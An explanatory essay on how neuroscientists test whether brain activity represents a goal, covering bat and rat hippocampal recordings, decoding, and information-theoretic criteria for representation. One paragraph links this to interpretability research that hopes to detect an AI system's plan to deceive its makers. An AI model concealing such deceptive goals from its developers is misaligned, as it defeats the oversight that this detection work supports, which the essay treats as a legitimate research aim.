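# Goals and values in animal brains, and what they suggest about finding goals inside artificial neural networks

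## What it would mean to find a goal in a brain

A rat crosses a maze to get to water, and a salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched. Here, a goal means the state of affairs that an animal or other system is acting to bring about. Neuroscientists have recorded brain activity that varies with the direction of an animal's destination, the value of its options, and the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. Whether any of this activity amounts to a goal inside the brain that a researcher could locate, read and change depends on both the recordings and what would count as finding one.

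Scientific American's *How Do Brain Cells Tell Us Where We’re Going?* describes an experiment in which Ayelet Sarel and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science trained Egyptian fruit bats to fly complicated paths and then land at a particular spot, where they could eat and rest. Some neurons in the hippocampus, a brain structure needed for memory and navigation, kept firing according to the direction of the landing spot even when a curtain hid it from the bats' sight and echolocation.

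The bat's goal is to be on the perch behind the curtain, but that has not happened yet, so it cannot be what steers the bat. It may never happen. A salmon can head for its home stream after the stream has dried up, an example that Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, uses against attempts to define goals by outward behaviour alone. Something in the animal now must therefore do the steering. It could be a distinct state that specifies the perch, or many processes that together get the bat there without any of them specifying the perch.

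### Recording neurons and reading them

A neuron keeps a small voltage across its membrane. When input from other neurons pushes that voltage past a threshold, it swings by about a tenth of a volt and back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the cell's output fibre and makes other neurons more or less likely to spike. Spikes from a given cell look much alike, so researchers mostly count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, which ranges from almost none to a hundred or more.

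A fine wire beside a neuron picks up its spikes and usually those of several neighbours, so software sorts the spikes by shape. Silicon probes with hundreds of contacts extend this method to hundreds of cells at once. In calcium imaging, a microscope films neurons containing a protein that brightens when calcium flows in, which happens when a cell spikes. This can cover thousands of cells and shows where each one sits, but it blurs the timing of spikes. Functional MRI, the usual method in people, measures blood oxygen, and each point in the image averages over a very large number of neurons. Even the largest single-cell recordings cover a small share of a mammal's brain, since even a mouse has roughly 70 million neurons.

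A neuron's tuning is the way its firing rate varies with some quantity, and a tuning curve plots that relationship. A head-direction cell might fire forty times a second when a rat's head points north-east and hardly at all when it points anywhere else, which gives a curve with a single hump. Place cells fire when the animal is in one part of a room, and grid cells fire at many places spaced in a regular pattern. A tuning curve holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Jacob Olson and colleagues found that 47 of 542 cells in rats fired when the animals ran either way along one axis, for example north or south but not east or west. The same cells stopped firing when the rats foraged in an open space.

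A single cell is a poor guide because its firing is noisy and a middling rate could come from either side of the hump. Decoding means using a statistical model to estimate a quantity from recorded activity, generally that of many cells together. Suppose a neuron fires eight spikes on average in the half second before a rat turns left, and two before it turns right. On a new trial it fires seven. If the counts scatter as independent random events do (a Poisson distribution), a count of seven is about forty times as probable before a left turn as before a right one. If the rat turns each way equally often, the odds that it is about to turn left are also about forty to one. With more neurons, the decoder multiplies their ratios, provided their noise is independent.

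The same reasoning covers a continuous quantity x, such as direction. If neuron i has the tuning curve fᵢ(x) and fires nᵢ spikes in a window of length T, and every x is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is the x that maximises

Σ nᵢ log fᵢ(x) − T Σ fᵢ(x).

Researchers fit the curves on some trials and test the decoder on others, because a model with enough free parameters can match any data it was fitted to.

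A successful decoder shows that the activity carries information about the turn, but not that the rat's brain uses that information. The hum of a computer's fan varies with how hard the processor is working, so you could decode the workload from a recording of it, but the processor doesn't use the hum. Brain activity that merely varies with a quantity in this way is a neural correlate of it. Activity is a representation only if it carries information about something and the rest of the system uses it as information about that thing. A decoder can also succeed because the neuron is tracking something other than the turn. A cell that fires before left turns might track the position of the head, the smell of the left-hand corridor, or how much water the rat expects to find.

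### One rat and two wells

That last possibility is a constant problem, because goals, rewards and two kinds of value rise and fall together in most experiments. But they don't always do so. For example, a thirsty rat at a fork might turn left, where a well gives ten drops of water on half of all visits and nothing on the rest. The well on the right gives four drops every time.

The rat's goal is to be drinking at the left well. The reward is whatever it gets there, ten drops or none. Economic value is how much an option is worth to the chooser, measured on one scale for all kinds of goods. If value depended only on the average number of drops, the left well would score five and the right well four. But a rat that dislikes gambles may value the right well more, and one that has drunk its fill will value both near zero. If someone fills the right well with sugar solution, its value is still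 measured on the same scale as the value of the water.

Expected future reward is the sum of rewards predicted to follow from a situation:

V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | s],

where s is the situation, the r's are the rewards still to come and E means the average over what might happen. Many versions count later rewards for less. Reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward by trial and error, calls this quantity "value" as well, an unlucky overlap with the economic term. The two behave quite differently. Say the rat has twenty trips left in the session, always goes left, and stays equally thirsty throughout. At the fork it can expect a hundred drops. Before its last trip it can expect five. Its goal has not changed, and the left well is worth as much to it as before, yet the expected future reward has fallen by 95 per cent.

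That sum also depends on what the rat will do. Over the twenty trips, it could expect eighty drops if it always went right and ninety if it chose at random. Each of these is a policy, a rule or set of tendencies that gives the action to take in each situation. A policy is often written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s.

An experimenter can separate a rat's goal from the value of its options by varying the water in two wells. If both wells hold the same amount, going left and going right have equal value but different goals, so a neuron that fires only before trips to the left is not tracking value, though it may be tracking the turn. Doubling the water in the left well makes going left more valuable, but a rat heading there still has the same goal.

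### Stored goals and tacit goals

The rat's policy might be to turn left at the fork, keep going in the corridor, and lick at the spout. None of these rules specifies the left well as the destination. A rat with only these rules would reach the water as reliably as one that kept the well in mind, as long as nobody moved anything.

A stored goal is a distinct internal state that specifies the goal, lasts while the system pursues it and helps to select the system's actions. Changing that state changes what the system pursues. A thermostat's setting, for example, specifies a temperature that the device compares with the room's, and changing the setting makes the device bring the room to a different temperature. Okasha describes some animal behaviour similarly, as the result of an inner state that represents the goal and that the system compares with the actual situation. A tacit goal, by contrast,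 is one that an observer correctly ascribes to a whole system although no separate internal state specifies it.

Some impressive animal behaviour seems to need no stored goal. A female cricket picks out the song of a male of her own species, turns towards him and walks until she arrives. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) discusses Barbara Webb's research, which traced this behaviour to a single special-purpose mechanism. The cricket's tracheal tube transmits sound at the frequency of her species' song, and each burst of song drives one bout of turning and walking, so she needs no map or planned route. Hunting *Portia* spiders scan the terrain and then make detours that take their prey out of sight. Okasha cites experiments that found they do this using a rule of thumb based on whether horizontal lines are present in their field of view, although it looks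 even more deliberate than the cricket's behaviour.

Behaviour can expose some of these cases. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson's test is to make a reward unattractive to a rat that has learned to press a lever for it. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. If it stops, its pressing depended on the outcome's current value to it. This is evidence of something beyond a fixed routine, but it doesn't show what form that something takes in the brain.

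The best-known example of a tacit state is a chess program that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. A programmer had complained of a rival's program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". We could also say that it wants its queen out early. The description is useful because an opponent who accepts it can expect to chase that queen around the board. But Dennett wrote that although the program contains explicit representations, nothing in it amounts to "I should get my queen out early"; the tendency emerges from processes that are about other things.

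Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on explicit inner representations, and he answered by separating representations from the rules that govern them. The program represents positions on the board but never consults a rule about early queen moves, so his theory does not require it to contain one. When a state has its effects by being consulted, however, Fodor insisted that there must be an explicit representation. Both men accept that a system can behave as if it followed a rule that it nowhere represents. They disagree about how much of thought works this way.

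Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked what might be happening inside such a program and described several possibilities that would look the same to an opponent. The code might contain a general rule to bring out the highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. These circumstances tend to arise early, when that piece is the queen, so the program does form an explicit goal of deploying the queen as it runs, even though its code never mentions early queen moves. Or the program might consider its weaker pieces first and move on to the queen only if nothing scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggression, few opening moves will pass, and the program will bring out the queen too soon. Or the program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in this last case the goal really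 belongs to the opponent.

Cummins adds a version in which the code does contain the line "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The program executes that line without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled, so Cummins refuses to say that the program believes it should move the queen. Deleting the line would stop the early queen moves. A part of a brain could likewise be easy to find, and completely control a behaviour, without representing a goal. Cummins's first version, in which the code has no such line, suggests that a search of the brain's wiring, the nearest thing it has to code, could miss a goal. That goal might still appear in the brain's moment-to-moment firing as the animal acts.

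### The visitor who asks for the university

A more radical doubt is that the search itself rests on a confusion. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, imagined a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge for the first time, who is shown the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the university is. He has already seen it, because the university is the way all those places are organised, but he mistakenly expected one more institution of the same sort. Ryle called this a category mistake, which means treating something as if it belonged to a kind it does not belong to. In another of his examples, a newcomer to cricket watches the bowlers, batsmen and fielders and wonders which player supplies the team spirit, which is roughly the keenness with which they all do their jobs.

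Ryle was attacking the idea of the mind as a hidden thing working alongside the body, but a neuroscientist could make the same mistake as his visitor, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Having found neurons for place, heading and speed, she might ask which ones hold the goal, when the goal may just be the way all this activity fits together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains that, on Ryle's view, people defend a claim about what someone wants by pointing to what that person says and does, and they can be right without knowing anything about the machinery. Whether something is a category mistake still has to be argued case by case. The encyclopedia's *Category Mistakes* says that an informative definition of the term has proved hard to give, and that it is unclear how Ryle's use of it against theories of mind relates to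 standard examples such as "Saturday is in bed".

Dennett uses a more everyday comparison in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*. A customer with an overdraft would be foolish to picture a box of negative money in the vault, because a bank balance consists in what the bank is disposed to do, such as which payments it will honour and what interest it will charge. Dennett leaves the question of how the bank keeps track of this to technicians. It is still a legitimate question, and for an ordinary bank the answer includes a stored record in a ledger, which a clerk can look up and which, if altered, changes how the bank treats the customer. Experiments can provide evidence about whether a bat's brain contains anything like that record.

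People who study artificial neural networks, computer systems that acquire their abilities through training, face the same uncertainty. Some hope to read a system's goals from its internals, especially any plan to deceive its makers. Others doubt that the internals contain any such thing to read, and *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* takes that possibility seriously. These researchers look to brains because neuroscientists have spent decades recording from, decoding and interfering with networks that plainly pursue goals.

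## Tests for whether brain activity represents a goal

Neuroscientists have recorded brain activity for decades but still have no agreed standard for calling it a representation. In a survey, they reported much uncertainty about which findings would count as evidence for one. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) try to spell out the standard that researchers already follow implicitly. On their account, activity is sensitive to a feature if it carries information about that feature, and specific to it if the feature explains much of the activity's variation. The activity is invariant to other features if they make no further difference to it, and functional if the rest of the brain uses the information.

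Pohl and colleagues use the example of a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them while a researcher records brain activity. Suppose some of this activity rises for ripe apples. If all the ripe apples are red, the activity may be tracking colour instead of ripeness. The researcher can test this with a variety that can stay green when ripe. Experiments on goals also need cases that separate the goal from the things that usually accompany it, and Pohl and colleagues' formulas for the first three properties show why.

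### Measuring information in bits

The formulas rest on entropy, which measures how uncertain you are about something before you look. It is highest when there are many possibilities and all are equally likely, and zero when you already know the answer. For a quantity x with possible values xᵢ,

H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ),

in units called bits. The conditional entropy H(s | r) is the uncertainty about s that remains, on average, once you know r. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing r reduces the uncertainty:

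I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r).

It comes out the same if you swap s and r.

If the thirsty rat at the fork heads for the left well on half of its trips and the right well on the other half, its goal has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a cell that is either active or quiet indicates the correct well on 90 per cent of trips to each well. The uncertainty left after observing the cell is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the cell carries about 0.53 bits. This is well below 1 bit because guessing would already be right half the time, and nothing marks the trips on which the cell is wrong.

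If s is the feature of interest, r the neural response and n some other feature, Pohl and colleagues define

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s).

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the goal that the activity removes. Specificity is the share of the activity's variation that the goal explains. Invariance depends on how much of the activity's remaining variation the other feature explains when the goal is held fixed.

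The rat's cell scores 0.53 for both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose it also fires in bursts when the rat runs fast and evenly when it runs slowly, and that the rat runs fast on half its trips to each well. The response can then take four equally likely forms, so its entropy is 2 bits. Sensitivity to the goal is still 0.53, but specificity falls to 0.27. With the goal fixed, 1.47 bits of variation remain and speed explains 1 of them, so invariance to speed is only 0.32. A researcher who ignored the difference between bursts and even firing would get the original scores again. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, an earlier draft of the framework, allow this kind of simplification only if the part of the activity the researcher keeps is the part that the rest of the brain uses.

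Researchers rarely know the true probabilities, so they usually estimate sensitivity from how well a decoder performs. This gives a lower limit on sensitivity, because the decoder may be too simple or have too little data to find all the information in the activity. So if one decoder reads the goal more accurately than another reads the heading, the second decoder may just be worse.

### When the animal always faces its goal

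In many experiments the animal faces where it is going. If the rat always faces its chosen well, its heading n leaves no uncertainty about its goal s, so H(s | n) is zero. The natural check, sensitivity with the heading held fixed, I(s; r | n) / H(s | n), is then zero divided by zero, and recording more cells or more trips won't help. The invariance formula is even less helpful. It gives a perfect score of 1 to a cell driven entirely by heading, because the heading doesn't vary once the goal is fixed and so can't explain any of the cell's activity.

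The experimenter has to separate the rat's goal from its heading, as some mazes do. Suppose the rat faces the well it has chosen on only 80 per cent of trips, and that we record two cells. The first cell's activity indicates the goal correctly 90 per cent of the time, whatever the heading. The second cell's activity indicates the heading equally reliably and is unaffected by the goal.

| Measure | Rat always faces its goal, either cell | Rat faces its goal on 80% of trips, goal cell | Rat faces its goal on 80% of trips, heading cell |
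|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to goal | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Sensitivity to goal, heading fixed | undefined | 0.50 | 0 |
| Invariance to heading | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

The heading cell still carries some information about the goal, so a decoder trained on it would beat chance. Only holding the heading fixed reveals that the cell encodes heading rather than the goal.

Holding the heading fixed can also reveal an otherwise hidden signal. For example, a rat might be on a straight track with a well at each end, facing either way at random whatever its goal, and a cell might fire whenever the chosen well is behind the rat. The cell is active on half the trips to each well and half the time for each heading, so its sensitivity to either one alone is zero, and a search for cells that fire more for the left well than for the right would miss it. But if you know which way the rat is facing, you can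 tell the goal exactly from the cell's activity. The 2024 draft works through the same pattern, which logicians call exclusive or, and concludes that such a cell represents the combination. In this case, the combination is the direction of the well relative to the rat's body, which the rat needs to know in order to turn round.

### From carrying information to using it

The computer fan whose hum varies with the processor's workload could score well on all three measures. Pohl and colleagues therefore treat functionality as causal, and no measure of information can establish causation by itself. A signal might spill over into a brain area that does nothing with it. Another area might monitor what the animal is doing, so that its activity follows a decision without contributing to it.

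Researchers can look for hints that an animal uses some brain activity by keeping conditions identical and testing whether random variation in the activity predicts what the animal does. The activity of single neurons in a monkey's visual cortex predicts, somewhat better than chance, which tilt the monkey will report even when the image contains no tilted pattern. A researcher could similarly test whether a rat's brain activity at the start of a trip predicts which of two equally full wells it will visit when there is no cue. Something unrecorded might still be driving both the activity and the choice, so the best evidence comes from changing the activity directly. When Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that respond to one direction of motion, monkeys more often reported motion in that direction.

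Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) had already proposed four criteria, which only partly match these, in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*. The activity must correlate with what it represents and help cause behaviour. Its causal role must be exclusive, so that no other activity could equally well be the representation. It must also have a purpose, so that misrepresentation is possible. Baker and colleagues judged that experiments usually establish only the correlation. Showing an exclusive role would take a comprehensive view of the nervous system, which was becoming possible only in small animals such as larval zebrafish.

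An exclusive role is a demanding requirement, since a brain may keep the same information in several places. If two groups of neurons both specify the left well and either can guide the rat there, silencing only one will not change where the rat goes. Baker and colleagues would not call either group *the* representation, though they allow that similar activity elsewhere may be part of one larger representation. Treating the two groups as parts of one representation seems better in this case. An experimenter who silences one area and sees no effect therefore has not shown that the area lacks a goal signal.

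The requirement of a purpose comes from cases such as an animal that flees when a dark shape grows rapidly in its view. The activity that makes it flee correlates best with a pattern of light, but a pattern of light is harmless, and researchers generally take the animal to be representing something dangerous. To justify this, they need a reason to think the activity is *supposed* to indicate danger, so that it is wrong when the shape is a harmless shadow. On one account, it is supposed to indicate danger because natural selection kept this activity for helping ancestors to escape. On another, the reason is what the activity contributes to the goals of the whole animal, where a goal is an outcome that the animal would adjust its behaviour to reach in many different circumstances. The second account assumes that the animal has goals, and under it a rat would have the same goal whether that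 goal was stored or tacit. The account can therefore help to explain what a piece of activity is for, but it cannot show that the brain contains a stored goal.

### Why a goal is harder to test for than an edge or a face

Pohl and colleagues limit their framework to representations that carry information about the past, present or future state of the world. They note that representations of goals "can occur independently of the state of the world", and they list goals among the things a fuller account would have to cover. Some of them have extended the framework to uncertainty, which is also not a feature of the surroundings, and the same problem of confounds arises there. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) points out that a blurry, low-contrast image makes people less sure of a line's tilt, so activity that represents their uncertainty should still vary with that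 uncertainty when the contrast stays the same.

Goals bring a further problem, because experimenters cannot set them directly. They can rotate a line on a screen and know its angle to a fraction of a degree, but when they train a rat or sound a tone that means "water on the left", they must infer what the rat then pursues. Suppose a cell's activity agrees with the tone on 90 per cent of trips. The cell may be unreliable, or it may follow the rat's goal perfectly while the rat ignores the tone one time in ten. In both cases the cell carries 0.53 bits of information about the tone, so this figure cannot distinguish between them.

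If an experimenter defines a rat's goal as the place where it ends up, any brain activity that steers the rat will look like a goal signal, even a command to turn left. A rat that sets out for the left well but takes a wrong turn will also be counted as having wanted the right well.

Error also works differently for goals than for perception. If a line is tilted by 30 degrees and the activity in someone's visual cortex stands for 25, the activity has misrepresented the line. When the rat is standing at the fork and its goal is to be drinking at the left well, the goal doesn't match the world either, but the rat is trying to remove that mismatch, so it isn't a mistake. The philosopher Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes descriptive states, which carry information about the world, from directive states, which shape what a system does.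 Descriptive representations can be true or false, while directive ones can be satisfied or unsatisfied. She argues that philosophers' accounts of representation focus almost entirely on the descriptive kind and don't explain when a directive state is a representation.

Ward's own answer starts with states that plainly do not represent an outcome. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle tends to contract, but the firing does not represent contraction, just as a heartbeat helps deliver oxygen without being an instruction to do so. Ward calls such states triggers. She contrasts them with a state in the premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements, that leads a monkey to grasp an object. The same state can produce different combinations of finger movements, depending on the object and the hand's starting position, but all of them end in a grasp. For Ward, a directive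 state represents an outcome only if it could help bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Its contribution must also be specific, which roughly means that small changes in the state produce correspondingly small changes in the outcome. The activity in the cerebellum that keeps a thrower balanced, for example, is necessary for the throw but does not represent throwing.

This distinguishes two states that might send the rat left, one that specifies the well and one that only produces a left turn. The second is a trigger, like the line of chess code that brings the queen out early. If someone blocks the left-hand corridor and the only way round starts on the right, a rat with only the trigger will turn left into the barrier, but a state that specifies the well could send it right. Ward's condition that the contribution be specific also matters here. Thirst is more than a trigger,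 because it leads a rat to water by many routes, but making the rat thirstier does not redirect it from one well to the other. So thirst might represent drinking, but not drinking at the left well.

Some critics think the framework is too permissive. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that the findings Pohl and colleagues rely on can be explained just as well by a "causal mediator", a link in the chain between stimulus and response that need not represent anything. They want evidence of how later computations use the state. This demand seems right for goals, because a trigger is such a link and can both correlate with the goal and cause the behaviour.

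### A four-part test for a stored goal

None of these papers gives a test for a stored goal. The four-part test used from here on is a new combination, assembled here from their criteria and the definition of a stored goal:

1. The activity specifies the target, and not merely the animal's heading, its position or the size of the reward.
2. It lasts while the animal pursues the target, including when the target is out of sight.
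3. Later stages of processing use it to choose actions.
4. Changing it changes what the animal pursues, and leaves the animal's knowledge and skills intact.

The thermostat's setting passes because it also stays the same as the room warms, and turning the dial does not affect the thermometer or the boiler.

To show that activity in a rat's brain specifies its target, researchers need several comparisons. The two wells should hold equal amounts of water, and the rat should approach each from different places and sometimes face away from it. The activity should also change when the rat knows where the left well is but is not going there. Researchers usually treat stability across tasks as evidence for a representation, but a memory of the well's location might also be stable, whereas activity that represents a goal should disappear when the rat gives up that goal.

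If activity lasts while the target is out of sight, it can't be just a brief response to a tone or to the look of the well. The same cells need not fire throughout, however. Mace observes in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that researchers are often vague about what physically carries a representation, which might be neurons, spikes, chemical processes or something else. If the firing stops halfway down the corridor and the rat still goes to the correct well, the goal may have been tacit from then on, or it may have been held by something the electrodes cannot detect.

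Showing that the brain uses a representation takes more than showing that the activity predicts success. In *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, Brooke-Wilson (2019) imagines people judging how heavy objects are from pictures. A researcher might be able to decode weight from their brain activity, and that activity might predict how well they do, even if the brain represents only texture and people reason that rocky things are heavy. A test of use can also miss a real representation, because a brain can represent something that never affects the decision being tested. He suggests also looking for related representations. If the visual system represents a falling object's weight, it should also predict how deeply the object will dent a pillow. If activity in the rat specifies the left well, blocking the corridor should change the activity that specifies the next turn but not the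 activity that specifies the well.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Destroying part of the hippocampus might stop a rat from reaching the left well, but perhaps only because the rat can no longer find its way. Even a precise intervention can change behaviour by changing something other than the goal. In one experiment that Pohl and colleagues describe, researchers stimulated place cells tuned to a spot where a rat had previously found a reward, and the rat behaved as it would at that spot even though it was somewhere else. This is good evidence that the brain uses those cells to represent location. The simplest explanation is that the stimulation changed where the rat thought it was without changing its goal.

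In another experiment, researchers waited until a rat was asleep and gave it rewarding brain stimulation whenever a particular place cell fired. After waking, the rat headed for that cell's place. The procedure changed what the rat pursued by teaching it that the place was rewarding, but did not identify the state that specified the place as the rat walked there. Stronger evidence would come from switching the proposed goal state from the left well to the right mid-trip and seeing the rat take a sensible route to the right well, even one it had never taken from that point. Its estimate of the water in each well should stay the same, because a rat that suddenly valued the right well more would also change course.

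Evidence on each part comes in degrees, as *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* notes of the criteria it lists, and different experiments may supply evidence on different parts. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the electrodes may have missed the relevant cells or the decoder may have missed the relevant pattern. Behaviour can also justify positing a state that nobody has recorded. Aizawa, in *Evidence for Representation*, calls this kind of reasoning abductive. Dickinson's lever-pressing test can support such an inference, but it cannot show where the state is or whether an experimenter could change it to give the rat a different goal.

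## Neurons that signal the direction of a goal in bats and rats

The bats that landed on a perch behind a curtain are a good first case for the four-part test, because something in their brains tracked a target they could not sense. In *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats*, Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017) released three Egyptian fruit bats in a room nearly six metres long, with banana on its only perch. The bats chose when to land. An average flight covered 16 metres in under eight seconds, so it looped around the room several times. A wireless device recorded a total of 309 neurons during the flights in CA1, a part of the hippocampus that contains many place cells.

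For the main recordings, the perch stood in the middle of the room, so a bat could fly towards it, past it or away from it in any compass direction. If the perch had stood against the north wall, flying towards the goal would have been much the same as flying north.

### Measuring the direction of the perch

Sarel and colleagues calculated the angle between the bat's heading and the perch at each moment of flight:

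γ = α − φ,

where φ is the direction in which the bat is flying and α is the direction from the bat to the perch. With angles measured anticlockwise, γ is zero when the bat is flying straight at the perch, 90 degrees when the perch is directly to its left, and 180 degrees when the perch is behind it.

Of the 309 neurons, 58 (19 per cent) fired at rates that depended on this angle, and the proportion in each of the three bats was between 14 and 22 per cent. The researchers counted a cell only if it was more sharply tuned than in 95 per cent of 1,000 shuffled versions of its recording, in which they shifted its spikes in time by a random amount. About 15 of 309 untuned cells would pass this test by chance, but each cell also had to meet several other criteria, such as having similar tuning in odd and even minutes.

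Some of these cells fired only when the bats flew directly toward the landing site, although Scientific American described all of them this way. The cells' preferred angles covered the whole circle, with more of them near zero (straight ahead), so some cells fired most when the landing site was to one side of the bat or behind it. A bat on a detour could use this range of cells to tell how far off course it was.

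### Ruling out place and heading

A place cell can look as if it is tuned to the goal. Suppose a bat usually crosses the north-east corner of the room with the perch on its left. A cell that fires in that corner will then fire mostly when the perch is on the left, whatever the cell is actually responding to. Sarel and colleagues therefore worked out what goal tuning each cell would appear to have if it responded only to place:

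r̂(γ) = Σ p(x, y, γ) r(x, y) / Σ p(x, y, γ).

Here r(x, y) is the cell's firing rate at each place, p(x, y, γ) is the share of time the bat spent there with the perch at angle γ, and the sums run over all places. They also predicted the cell's place map from its goal tuning, and kept the cell only if goal direction explained its firing better than place did. None of 5,625 simulated place cells passed, so place tuning alone almost certainly did not produce the goal tuning of the 58 cells.

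Of the 58 neurons, 26 had no significant place tuning. The other 32 were tuned to both place and goal direction, but they fired much less in their preferred place when the perch lay opposite their preferred angle.

The evidence against heading as the explanation is weaker. When Sarel and colleagues ran the same comparison for the bat's heading, goal direction better explained 41 of the 58 cells, but they did not exclude the other 17. Their cameras also could not show which way the head was pointing, so they used flight direction instead. The clearest cases are the 18 cells tuned to goal direction but not to place or head direction, about 6 per cent of all the neurons recorded.

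### Hiding the perch and moving it

Two of the bats began each recording day with the perch behind a curtain that blocked sight, echolocation and smell. The perch's exact position behind the curtain changed from day to day, so the bats had to relearn it. Using only the parts of each flight when the bat could not see the perch, Sarel and colleagues found that 43 of 158 cells (27 per cent) were tuned to its direction. The cells were less sharply tuned to the edges of the curtain, and their tuning was the same whether the bat then flew in from the left or the right. This is good evidence that the signal came from memory. However, 30 per cent of cells were tuned this way in one bat and 9 per cent in the other, which implies that about 41 of the 43 cells came from a single animal.

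The researchers then moved the perch to the centre of the room while the recording continued. Of the 43 cells, 27 lost their tuning to the spot behind the curtain, some abruptly. In a handful of cells the tuning faded over 10 to 15 minutes, and this lingering tuning may have been a trace of the old location. Simulations showed that changes in the bats' flight paths could not explain the losses.

Of 74 cells tuned to at least one of the two perch positions, 60 were tuned to only one. Most of the cells therefore did not signal the direction of whatever goal the bat currently had, because a cell that did would have switched from one position to the other. Since a different set of cells was tuned to each goal, the rest of the brain could in principle identify the goal from which cells were tuned.

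Moving the perch changed what the bats knew as well as their goal. A cell that tracked the remembered position of the perch, whether or not the bat was flying there, would also have lost its tuning once the bat learned that the perch had gone. This is a real possibility because the tuning was much the same in the first and second halves of a flight, even though a bat looping around the room may not have decided to land until late in the flight. An experiment could separate memory from pursuit by using two fixed perches and having the bat fly sometimes to one and sometimes to the other.

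### Distance, or the expectation of reward

Sarel and colleagues set up two identical platforms for a fourth bat, but they used those recordings only to study distance. In the original three bats, 49 of the 309 cells (16 per cent) fired most at a particular path distance from the perch, meaning the length of the route the bat still had to fly. The fourth bat supplied five more such cells. Two of these, shown in detail, fired when the bat was close to whichever platform it was about to land on. Both platforms were in view throughout, so the firing depended on which one the bat chose, not only on its knowledge of the room. But the cells fired in the same way for both platforms, so their firing indicated how far the bat had to go but not which platform it was flying to.

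More than half of the distance cells fired most within two metres of the perch, and Sarel and colleagues caution that these may signal that a reward is imminent. They could not easily separate distance from reward, because landing to rest is itself rewarding for a flying bat, and for the same reason they did not vary the amount of food. They argue that the remaining cells, some of which fired most as far as ten metres before landing, did not reflect expected reward. This seems right for the simplest kind of expectation, which should grow until the bat lands. The evidence for distance cells is also weaker in general, because the criteria for identifying them did not include a comparison with shuffled data.

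### Working back from the angle to the perch

The goal-direction cells measure a relation between the bat and the perch, and many different perches could give the same angle. Suppose the bat is one metre from the west wall and one metre from the south wall, flying east, and the cells indicate that the perch is 45 degrees to its left. The perch must lie to the north-east, but it could be anywhere along that line. If it is also 2.8 metres away, it must be three metres from each wall. In general,

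x_G = x + d cos(φ + γ) and y_G = y + d sin(φ + γ),

where (x, y) is the bat's position, (x_G, y_G) is the perch's and d is the straight-line distance between them. To recover the target from the angle, you would therefore also need the bat's position, its heading and the distance.

A second direction reading, taken from a different place, could replace the distance. If the bat later passes a point three metres from the west wall and one metre from the south wall, flying north with the perch straight ahead, the lines from the two readings cross at the perch. This works only if the goal is the same for both readings.

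The hippocampus seems to have most of the information needed to locate the perch. Place cells supply the bat's position, and some CA1 cells in bats are tuned to heading. The formula also needs straight-line distance, which can differ greatly from path distance; the average flight was more than twice as long as the room's diagonal. Sarel and colleagues found a subset of cells tuned to straight-line distance, often together with direction. So the necessary information may well be there, but the recordings do not show that the bat's brain ever combines it.

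The angle changes every time the bat turns, although the goal stays the same, so it is more like the gap between a thermostat's setting and the room's temperature than like the setting itself. The bat's brain may work out the angle from a separate record of where the perch is, as a thermostat works out the gap from its setting. But a bat could also learn the angle and distance once and then update them for each of its own movements, in which case they would be its only record of the perch's position.

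### A new kind of cell, or a new job for place cells

Nachum Ulanovsky, the senior author of the bat study, told Scientific American that his team had found "a totally new kind of neuron". Hugo Spiers, who studies navigation at University College London, called the findings "hugely important" but did not think the neurons were a new type. In his view, the findings showed that place cells process more diverse information than researchers had assumed. He also thought they supported, at the level of single cells, his own group's brain-scanning study of people navigating London's Soho, *The Hippocampus and Entorhinal Cortex Encode the Path and Euclidean Distances* (Howard, Javadi and colleagues, 2014).

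The bat data fit both views, since 32 of the 58 cells were also tuned to place and 26 were not. If the same neurons carry both place and goal, intervening on them to change an animal's goal is likely to also disturb its sense of where it is.

Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, found something similar in the place cells of rats. Their maze had 61 hexagonal platforms that rose and fell separately. A rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring ones rose, stepped onto one of them, and repeated this until it reached the goal platform and got food. Often neither platform offered a direct route, so the rat had to take whichever one brought it closer. While it waited, it turned and looked in every direction, so Ormond and O'Keefe could measure each cell's firing when the rat faced away from the goal as well as towards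 it.

For each cell, they tested 986 points on and around the maze, rather than only the goal, and picked the one whose direction relative to the rat's head best accounted for the firing. With so many candidates, a good fit could easily arise by chance, so they repeated the search on 1,000 shuffled versions of the data and kept only cells whose fit beat 95 per cent of the best shuffled fits. Of 456 place cells in five rats, 142 (31 per cent) passed.

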